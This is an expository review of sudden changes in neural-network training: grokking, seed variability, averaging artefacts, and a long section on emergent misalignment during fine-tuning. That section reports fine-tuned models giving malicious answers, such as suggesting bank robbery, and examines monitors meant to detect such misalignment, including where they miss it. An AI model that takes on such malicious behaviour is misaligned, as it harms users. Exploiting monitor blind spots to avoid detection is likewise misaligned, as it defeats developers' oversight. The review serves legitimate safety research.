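A theory of grokking is more convincing if it predicts what an intervention will do. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Weight decay favours the circuit that gets the same result with smaller weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit needs the same weights for any number of examples, so below some critical amount of data the network should memorise.

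The theory therefore predicts that a network that has generalised will go back to memorising if it continues training on few enough examples. This happened on many tasks, and test accuracy often fell almost to zero. The theory also predicts partial generalisation near the critical size. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had generalised still had about 70% after further training on only 800–1,000. This dependence on history resembles hysteresis, although training from scratch may have found a less efficient version of the general solution.

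Before training the network, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated where it would end up in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. Their main task was to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. Each coordinate of the embedding assigns one number to every permutation, so it is a point in a 120-dimensional space. They used the symmetry of the task to derive the smallest subspaces in which a network can represent the full solution. There are two, each with 16 dimensions. The equivalent in modular addition is the cosine and sine of one frequency.

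In 20 ordinary runs, the networks memorised their data by step 390 but generalised at a median of step 64,050. When Jeong and colleagues kept the embeddings inside one of these subspaces, the median fell to 150. Projecting the embeddings into it once, before training, was nearly as effective. They also tried starting points with a varying share $\alpha_0$ of the embedding inside the subspace, and fitted the step at which the network generalised:

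$$\tau = t_0 + C\,\alpha_0^{-p}.$$

An ordinary network starts with a share of about 16/120, or 0.133. The formula, fitted without any ordinary runs, predicted a median of step 63,158 for those runs, which was 1.4% too early.

They also removed the subspace. If the embeddings can only distinguish even permutations from odd ones, for example, 60 answers fit every question equally well, so no network can exceed an accuracy of 1/60. Networks without the subspace levelled off at the maximum accuracy calculated in this way. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards the subspace long before test accuracy rose. Together, these results are strong evidence that finding the right features takes up most of the delay on these tasks. They also make it unnecessary to analyse a trained network first, but only for tasks whose symmetry is already known. The formula does not explain why ordinary runs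 generalised at such different times, from step 27,600 to step 160,500.

Evidence from a less direct intervention is more mixed. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a loss that made a transformer group its examples in a chosen way while it learned modular addition:

| Examples grouped by | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
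|---|---|
| No added loss | 10 of 10 |
| Their sum (correct) | 22 of 30 |
| Their difference (wrong, but needs the same circular features) | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

The contrast between the difference groups and the random groups suggests that the features matter more than the correct labels. The evidence that the correct structure shortens the delay is weaker. The correct structure produced the fastest single run, but at all three strengths of the added loss, the median run generalised later than without it, and some runs never generalised.

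Howe also tested whether the overall size of the weights could explain the results. Howe reproduced the weight sizes of the correctly grouped runs in 15 runs without the added loss, and none of them generalised. But keeping the weights small throughout training made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times faster. Weight size therefore affects the delay but does not explain the effect of the grouping.

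The weights usually shrink as a network groks, so the role of this shrinking had been unclear. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), some researchers think the weights must reach a suitable size before the network can generalise, while others think they can shrink only once the network has an efficient general solution. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that shrinking is not necessary for grokking. With an output function changed to prevent rounding errors, networks grokked without weight decay, and their weights did not shrink rapidly as they usually do.

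Interventions that only delay grokking are harder to interpret, because almost any disturbance can slow learning. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), grokking happened 5,020 steps later on average over ten seeds (p = 0.044) when each example's activations were blended with 10% of another's. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that suppressing a proposed warning signal delayed or prevented grokking on all three types of task. Boosting it sped up grokking on one type, had no effect on another and gave mixed results on the third.

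Changing a network's starting embeddings can also remove the jump. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), networks that started with embeddings from a smaller, weaker model improved continuously on tasks that normally show grokking. The task alone therefore does not determine whether the jump occurs.

### Is the change gradual or abrupt?

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift, but some physicists describe it as a phase transition. Hong and Hong, in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, cite a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable states. As regularisation or training time increases, the generalising state becomes the more stable of the two, and the network jumps to it. Others compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, which involves no phase transition. *Grokking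 as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) tested whether grokking is a phase transition by varying the size of the system. It rejects a smooth crossover but treats the type of transition as a separate question.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different things. A physicist may ask how the final state depends on a condition such as the amount of data, while Nanda and colleagues followed one network over time. A small change in the amount of data could decide whether a network generalises at all, even if every network that generalises builds its circuit gradually. Other experiments by Nanda and colleagues show that a network can improve suddenly without a delay in generalising. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences. When every example was new, so that it had nothing to memorise, it still improved suddenly as it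 formed induction heads. When they limited it to 512 examples, it first memorised them and generalised later.

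## Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning

Grokking is a sudden improvement in small networks, but large language models can also change for the worse during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

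If a model becomes misaligned abruptly during fine-tuning, and its internals change measurably when it does, developers might be able to stop training in time. Two 2025 studies looked for such a transition, and their results differ on whether the internal and behavioural changes happen together.

### Fine-tuning a single direction

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable change to some of the weight matrices:

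$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $r = 1$, then $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. For an incoming activation $x$, this adapter adds $\alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the layer's output. The vector $a$ therefore determines when the adapter acts, and $b$ determines the direction in which it pushes the activations. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, training adjusts 10,240 numbers instead of about 26 million.

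Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a rank-1 adapter of this kind in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime, with a peak in the gradient norm and a rotation of the learned vector. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, later repeated the experiment and describe how to measure the rotation. If $v_t$ is the vector at step $t$, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

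$$v_{t+5}-v_t \quad\text{and}\quad v_{t-5}-v_t.$$

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and 1 if it goes back the way it came.

A peak in this measure does not always mean a turn. Suppose the vector moves a distance $m$ every five steps along a straight line, and random jitter with a typical size of $\sigma$ shifts each measured position. The cosine is then about

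$$\frac{\sigma^2-m^2}{m^2+2\sigma^2}.$$

If $m = 5\sigma$, this gives −0.89. If the vector briefly slows to $m = \sigma$, the result is 0, the same as for a right-angled turn. Rao and colleagues guard against this by leaving out points where the vector barely moved.

To measure behaviour, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Following Turner and colleagues, they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

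### Why the scaling matters

Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, summarises Turner and colleagues' result as a transition within a narrow window of training steps, visible in the parameters and in scaling behaviour. Scaling means multiplying the learned change by some factor before testing the model.

A toy model shows why scaling can reveal a transition and why the choice of scaling factor matters. Let $\ell$ be the length of $b$, $\theta$ its angle to a direction that produces harmful answers, and $s$ the scaling factor. Suppose harmful answers appear once $s\,\ell\cos\theta$ exceeds 1. The length grows steadily with training step $t$, as $\ell = t/400$, while $\cos\theta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8 between steps 190 and 210.

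| Scaling factor | Step at which harmful answers appear |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 500 |
| 4 | About 200 |
| 40 | 100 |

The rotation is the same in all three rows. Without scaling, behaviour changes 300 steps after the rotation, when the vector has grown long enough. With a scaling factor of 4, it changes sharply at the rotation, and with a factor of 40, it changes before the rotation. A scaled test can therefore show that the learned direction could already cause harm, but it does not show when an ordinary user would start to receive harmful answers.

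The measurements also overlap, because the rotation, the vector's length and the gradient norm all come from the adapter's few thousand numbers. They are as closely related as the measures Liu and Wang calculated from one correlation matrix. Answers to test questions are more independent evidence, although scaling the vector by hand makes the answers depend more directly on its direction.

### What a gradient-norm peak marks

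The gradient norm is the length of the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the trainable weights. It is large when small changes in those weights would change the loss a lot. LoRA usually starts with $b$ at zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first, and this alone can produce a peak. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are single numbers and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. The gradient norm is then

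$$|1-ab|\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, the gradient norm starts at 0.1. Under gradient descent with small steps, it climbs to about 0.54, then falls towards zero as $ab$ approaches 1. It rises because the gradient on each number increases as the other number grows, and falls because little error is left. The model has learned one thing without switching mechanisms. The peak comes when $ab$ is only about 1/3, so any behaviour that requires $ab$ to be near 1 will change later.

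A change in the data can raise the gradient norm too. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In a run with a larger, rank-32 adapter, the gradient norm spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched datasets. They call the only other spike, near step 200, spurious.

### Dividing the change in behaviour

Arnold and Lörch (2025) took a broader view of behaviour in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*. Instead of counting only misaligned answers, they looked for changes in the whole distribution of a model's outputs. Lörch and Arnold had already used this approach in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024). For each point in training, one averages the output distributions of the $L$ checkpoints before it, which gives $P$, and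 of the $L$ checkpoints after it, which gives $Q$. One possible distance between them is

$$D = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where $x$ runs over all possible texts. Nobody can list every text, but a language model gives a probability for any text it generates, so a sample is enough for an estimate. A peak in $D$ marks a rapid change, and researchers don't have to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. A larger $L$ makes the result less sensitive to one odd checkpoint but also blurs the date.

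To divide the change among aspects such as alignment and verbosity, one can reduce every answer to a single property and calculate the distance again. This distance can never exceed the one for the full texts, because throwing information away cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The ratio of the two is the share of the total change that the aspect captures. In this invented example, only length and alignment vary:

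| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short, aligned | 80% | 28% |
| Long, aligned | 20% | 68% |
| Short, misaligned | 0% | 2% |
| Long, misaligned | 0% | 2% |

The total distance is 0.52. Length alone accounts for 0.50 (96%) and alignment alone for 0.04 (8%). The shares add up to more than 100% because the two aspects overlap. A small share can still matter a great deal, since this model now gives a harmful answer 4% of the time.

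*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change that Arnold and Lörch measured. It also deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A peak in $D$ would therefore mostly show when the model's writing changed, so a researcher who wants to know when the model became harmful has to track alignment separately.

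### What survives a lag

Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later than the gradient-norm peak, and Truong describes the delay as considerable. If they are right, the two curves do not measure the same event, and the change in behaviour cannot have caused the peak unless the behavioural test missed the start of that change.

The lag could have several other explanations. The learned vector might turn first and affect behaviour only once it is long enough, as in the toy model. The gradient norm might mostly reflect the narrow task, such as writing insecure code, while broad misalignment develops afterwards by a different process. Or both might develop together, with the behavioural test detecting the misalignment later because it counts only badly misaligned answers. If 0.5% of answers are misaligned, for example, a test with 400 answers has about a 13% chance of finding none.

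Researchers could test the first two accounts against each other by taking one checkpoint from just before the rotation and one from just after, scaling both vectors to the same length, and comparing the answers. If the rotation causes the misalignment, only the later checkpoint should give harmful answers. If misalignment develops much later by another process, neither checkpoint should give them.

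A continuous measure of behaviour would address the third account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses one. For each unrelated question, it measures the margin between the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer and that of an aligned one. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would affect this margin. The calculated effects predicted which questions' margins would move most, with a correlation of 0.77–0.80, and the relationship was already present by step 20 of 375. Behaviour can therefore begin to shift long before a judge detects the change. But the calculation mostly predicted how easily each margin moves under any fine-tuning. The margin also rose, on average, in control runs that presented the same code as teaching material.

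Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that misalignment develops through a separate process, later than learning the coding task. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and looked for the last checkpoint at which a model was not significantly less aligned than one trained on secure code. By then, the models that became misaligned had on average learned 93% of the coding task. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and in one of these, Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. With a larger sample of answers, the test would detect smaller differences and so place the onset earlier.

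### Is the behavioural change abrupt?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), misalignment usually increased logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. None of the learning-rate schedules tested produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed much better aligned. This suggests that misalignment grows with learning rather than appearing at a special point. However, the paper compares misalignment with loss rather than time, so misalignment could still rise suddenly if the loss fell suddenly.

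A jump can also come from the way models turn scores into probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the score of the harmful one, relative to the other, rises steadily from −4 to 4. Its probability rises from 2% to 98%, and the middle half of that time takes it from 12% to 88%. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, observed similar sharp jumps when they trained small models with LoRA to prefer one word over a near-synonym. Their measure combines the model's probabilities with the similarity between its word vectors. Since LoRA left the word vectors unchanged, they conclude that the jumps came from the conversion into probabilities. However, the activations that feed into the scores did change, so the unchanged word vectors don't rule out a sudden reorganisation elsewhere in the model.

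Rao and colleagues' replication is the most direct challenge to Turner and colleagues. Rao's group trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, and the model became misaligned. The rotation measure peaked near step 200, but they found no match between this peak and the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the measure rose and fell many times, whether the model was learning from good or bad advice.

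This is strong evidence against treating every peak in the rotation as a sign of misalignment, but weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues' original transition. Rao and colleagues tested only one model, and they compared the rotation of the rank-1 adapter with a behaviour curve from the rank-32 adapter. They also don't describe scaling the adapter, and without scaling, a transition may not show in behaviour until much later.

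Rao and colleagues also found that one behavioural result, an apparently sudden and lasting change in alignment, was largely an effect of answer length. After the model was fine-tuned on bad advice, as few as 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign it, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

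### Interventions on the harmful direction

Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a direction in its activations that they associate with malicious characters. Pushing the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model the other way made it less so. They ran these tests after training, whereas several 2026 studies intervened during fine-tuning, which is more relevant to how misalignment develops.

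Nadaf had a model read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, which existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the directions mattered more while misalignment was forming than afterwards.

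But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, with adherence to the bad advice it was trained on falling from 0.902 to zero. The model may have stayed broadly aligned because it could no longer learn to behave badly, so the result does not isolate the step from narrow to broad misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, largely avoided this problem. They selected 20 features that could both cause and suppress misalignment, then added a penalty that applied only when fine-tuning moved a feature in the harmful direction. Averaged over six subjects, one setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and adherence to the narrow task by only about 4%. Penalizing random features did not work as well. With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned. They then found new features in the same layer that could also control misalignment, so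 the original features were the usual route to it but not the only one. Blocking the new features as well kept misalignment lower.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that an intervention can backfire. Removing a persona direction from a misaligned model cut its harmful answers from 21% to 10%. But when they pushed a model away from that direction while it trained on bad medical advice, harmful answers rose from about 24% to 50%. The increase occurred with all three seeds, and random pushes did not raise the rate. Nadaf describes their explanation as compensation, meaning that the push leads training to strengthen the direction.

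These experiments are good evidence that such directions help to cause misalignment, but none tested whether a sudden rotation is necessary. Researchers could test this by fixing the direction of $b$ just before the rotation and letting only its length grow. Another run could start with $b$ already pointing in its final direction. If the rotation is decisive, the first model should stay aligned and the second should become misaligned sooner than usual.

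### Probes as an early warning

If an internal change came before harmful behaviour, developers would have time to act. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their test questions did. The gradient norm and the rotation are less promising as warnings, because developers can recognise a peak only after it has passed, and the peaks that Rao and colleagues saw during training on good advice would have been false alarms. Nadaf's first-step reading would also give false alarms, since ordinary harmless chat scored higher on it than insecure code.

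In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor and measured its errors. They tracked how far a model's activations moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs used these movements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

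They tested the monitor on 36 new runs with four models. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms at 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate of misaligned answers passed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The monitor detects misalignment with fewer resources than repeated questioning, but it rarely gives advance notice. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably the early warnings.

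For a developer, the important figure is how many harmless runs trigger at least one alarm. With 13 checkpoints per run and a 2% chance of a false alarm at each, this would be 23% if the errors were independent, or 2% if they always occurred together. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs become dangerous and the monitor catches 98% of them:

| Harmless runs with a false alarm | Number of false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
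|---|---|---|
| 23% | 229 | 4% |
| 2% | 20 | 33% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% |

Nghiem and colleagues saw no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. All 12 runs used the same dataset of number sequences. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 varied harmless runs without a false alarm.

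These runs should include fine-tuning that changes a model a lot without making it harmful. Nghiem and colleagues did this in part by training models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitors' false-alarm rate across the experiment was only 0.9% per checkpoint. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define misalignment, counting a shift only if it is statistically significant and larger than the same model's drift under harmless fine-tuning.

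The error rates also apply only to conditions like those used for calibration. One version of the monitor, calibrated on models with 7–9 billion weights, missed every dangerous checkpoint in a Qwen model with 14 billion. After recalibration, it still missed 16%. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22%.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only leads to a fuller test of the model's answers, even the 23% rate might be tolerable, because developers would run about 24 tests for every dangerous run they caught, compared with 100 if they tested every run once. If an alarm stops training automatically, the same rate would interrupt nearly a quarter of harmless runs.

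## Comparing many training runs

Most claims about sudden changes during training rest on few runs. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, Chen and colleagues used three seeds, and Hoogland and colleagues used five. With more runs, researchers can measure how often a change occurs and how much its timing varies, and can rule out some explanations. Barak and colleagues, for example, rejected random search as an explanation of parity learning partly because none of their many runs succeeded early.

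### Fifty runs of one recipe

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 training runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family of language models. The collection has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and the new runs supply about 7,000 checkpoints. Every run lasts 143,000 steps. Runs of the same size use the same settings but different random seeds, so they start from different weights and train on different batches of text.

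Van der Wal and colleagues looked for training phases in two ways, first by tracking benchmark scores and training classifier probes for grammar and meaning. Both sets of scores began to improve around step 1,000 at every model size, and most of the probe scores levelled off around step 10,000.

They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states according to statistics of the weights, such as their mean and variance. They chose five states for every size. A stable run passes through the states in order, so it has four transitions. The table gives their average timing and spread across seeds, in thousands of steps, for four of the sizes:

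| Weights | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

These figures don't match the paper's text, which places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000. In the smaller models, the timing of each transition varies across seeds by a few thousand steps. In the largest, the first three transitions vary by more than 20,000 steps, even though the averages leave out two outlier runs. We can't tell why from the mean and spread alone, because many patterns would produce the same values. For example, seven runs with a first transition at step 10,000 and one at step 74,000 would give 18 ± 22.6 thousand steps.

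The transitions may also not be distinct events, because a hidden Markov model with five states has to divide a run into pieces even if the weights drift smoothly. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) developed the method and applied it to 40 runs of an image classifier whose training was smooth. All 40 passed through the same chain of states while the size of the weights kept growing. If a statistic grew in a straight line over 143,000 steps, dividing it into five equal parts would put the transitions at about steps 29,000, 57,000, 86,000 and 114,000, which is close to some of the later ones in the table. The agreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that training follows a common course, but weak evidence that the network goes through four separate reorganisations.

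Two runs of the largest model, seeds 3 and 4, stood out. Their loss spiked, and their final accuracy on at least one benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. In both, the weights entered the third state early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. Both runs began to deviate from the usual sequence long before their benchmark scores fell.

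Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, which limits the method's use as a warning. Their prediction from the number of checkpoints in each state had an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the largest model. But with only ten runs and five states, even unrelated counts would give an average $R^2$ of about 0.44, and much of the variation came from one very poor run.

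### Two outcomes from one recipe

On some tasks, runs with different seeds don't vary around a typical result but fall into two groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports such clusters on four tasks:

| Task | Runs per setting | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting over sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 | 250 | Success or failure at many model sizes |
| Adding numbers of length 40, after training on lengths up to 35 | 200 | Success or failure at many model sizes |
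| MMLU exam questions, which made up 10% of the training data | 80 | Near 0%, or 25% and above |
| Turning statements into questions, six-layer model | 80 | Mostly 100%, but some at 0% |

For the exam questions, the researchers took a finished model with 500 million weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further. The runs that scored near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. In the last task, two rules fit the training examples equally well. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. A score of 0% means the model consistently applied the wrong rule.

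When training runs cluster into successes and failures, progress with model size can look sudden or smooth depending on the seed. If models of four increasing sizes succeed with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average success rate rises in equal steps. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing failures up to some size and only successes above it. This looks like a breakthrough, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes.

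On the counting task, one seed gave a sharp breakthrough and another a nearly straight line. The researchers chose these two as the extremes of 250 seeds, so they don't show what usually happens. A smooth rise occurs when a series of models stays in the same cluster while that cluster's average score improves. On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The distribution did change abruptly when the models went from two layers to three, which is when success first became possible.

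### Why both findings can hold

*PolyPythias* mostly tracks broad averages over benchmarks, text and weights, whereas the clusters appear in particular skills for which training can produce different solutions. If a benchmark covered 400 independent skills, and each model had an equal chance of having or lacking each one, its score would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points. The clustered runs also look consistent on a broad measure, since the distribution of training loss across 80 seeds in the exam-question experiment had a single peak.

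The Pythia runs also differ more than their average scores suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions between runs with different seeds, using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. $\kappa$ settled at about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular options, this means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time.

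Ten seeds can easily miss a rare outcome. If 10% of runs end in a second cluster, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include none of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the training step at which Pythia models acquire particular capabilities varies randomly between seeds. So models in the same family can follow a consistent course overall and still acquire individual skills unpredictably.

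Sensitivity to the seed also depends on how researchers train the network. Hu and colleagues found that some transformers learned modular addition thousands of epochs earlier than others. Adding normalisation layers and making other stabilising changes greatly reduced the delay before the networks generalised and made training less sensitive to the seed. They made the image classifier's runs diverge by removing its normalisation layers and the connections that let signals skip layers.

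### When different seeds agree

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured directly how similar the Pythia runs are. They used five of the ten seeds and calculated the average KL divergence between two runs' predictions for the next token. Agreement between seeds went through four phases:

| Steps | Agreement between seeds | Predictions |
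|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Tokens in proportion to their overall frequency |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | The models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | In-context learning improves |

In the third phase, the loss keeps falling while the models become less alike. This can happen because two models can both get closer to the true probabilities while making different errors. Suppose four words have true probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and two models initially give each word 0.25. Later, one model gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05. Each model's divergence from the truth falls from 0.37 to 0.05 nats, while the divergence between the models rises from 0 to 0.21 nats.

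The models never fully converged on rare words, and by the end of training, models with different seeds were further apart on these words than at the start. The smallest models finished about as far apart overall as they began.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, because the last phase begins at about the time in-context learning improves. This evidence is weak because the learning rate also peaks around step 2,000, at the end of the warm-up, and every seed has the same schedule. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up may distort the phases. The three smallest models have identical learning rates but converge differently, so the schedule can't fully explain convergence, but it could still determine when the last phase begins. The timing of that phase is also approximate, because the number of steps doubles between the checkpoints they used.

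### How averaging hides a jump

Suppose that the invented bracket model trains with five seeds, and in each run its accuracy jumps from 20% to 90% within 100 steps. The jumps begin at steps 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400. The average accuracy is then:

| Step | 600 | 700 | 900 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 20% | 34% | 48% | 62% | 76% | 90% |

The average climbs by about 7 points per 100 steps, a tenth of the speed of the change in each run. With many runs whose onsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, jumps of height $h$ give an average curve with a maximum slope of about

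$$\frac{h}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.4\,h}{\sigma}.$$

The slope of the average therefore depends on how much the onsets vary, and hardly at all on how fast each network changes.

According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, psychologists warned as early as the 1930s against averaging results across animals, because the average hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each went suddenly from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times, so their average accuracy rose gradually.

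An average can also have a spike that most of the runs lack. If one run out of five has a spike of height 1 and the others are flat, the average has a spike of height 0.2.

### How alignment creates one

The usual remedy is to shift each run in time so that its jump falls at zero, and then average the runs. This recovers a real jump, but it can also produce one when the runs have none.

Suppose a probe's true value is 50% throughout training, and it is measured at 50 checkpoints in each run with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The steepest rise between consecutive checkpoints in a run will average just over 6 points. If a researcher aligns the runs at this rise and averages them, the result is about 50% until the last checkpoint before the rise, where it dips to 47%. It then jumps to 53% at the next checkpoint and returns to about 50%.

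The return to 50% might make a careful reader suspicious, but a probe that drifts at random gives a more convincing result. If it changes 50 times by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 points, its largest upward change averages 4.5 points. After alignment, the average curve is almost flat, rises by 4.5 points in one interval and is then almost flat again.

Adding runs strengthens the illusion because it smooths the rest of the curve without reducing the jump. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) explains the same effect in image processing. If researchers shift images of pure noise to match a portrait of Einstein as closely as possible and then average them, the result resembles the portrait. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) points out that adding images can make the resemblance clearer.

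Alignment is safe when the jump is large compared with the noise. People in Smith and Ell's data went from 55% to 96% correct when they discovered a rule, and simulations confirmed that almost all of this change was real. But the accuracy of ALCOVE, a computer model that learns gradually, also seemed to jump. Smith and Ell froze its weights just before the apparent jump, tested it for much longer, and found that its accuracy was already above 90%.

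The same check is easy for neural networks, since a checkpoint is already a frozen copy. Researchers can choose the alignment point with one set of test data and draw the curve with another. This removes false jumps caused by noisy testing, but not those caused by random drift in the weights. To handle drift, they can align the runs using only one probe and average the results of another. If the two probes' errors are independent, the average should jump at the alignment point only if the two really change together.

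### Onset times in each run

A paper that reports only an average, whether or not the runs were aligned first, leaves out what readers need to judge a sudden change. The simplest solution is to plot every run. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) plots them all because each run became stable along its own path, and an average would have shown variation that no single run had.

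A comparison of training runs needs to state how it defines onset and list every onset time, or at least give a measure of spread, because onset times can vary widely between runs. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights to add modulo 10, and across ten seeds test accuracy jumped anywhere between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured waiting times before a sudden drop in loss and found standard deviations over three seeds of between 22% and 71% of the mean.

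This variation is useful when there are two probes. Suppose that five runs have these onsets for head 5's attention and for bracket accuracy:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 5 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Brackets, if the two are linked | 700 | 900 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Brackets, if they are not | 1,300 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 900 |

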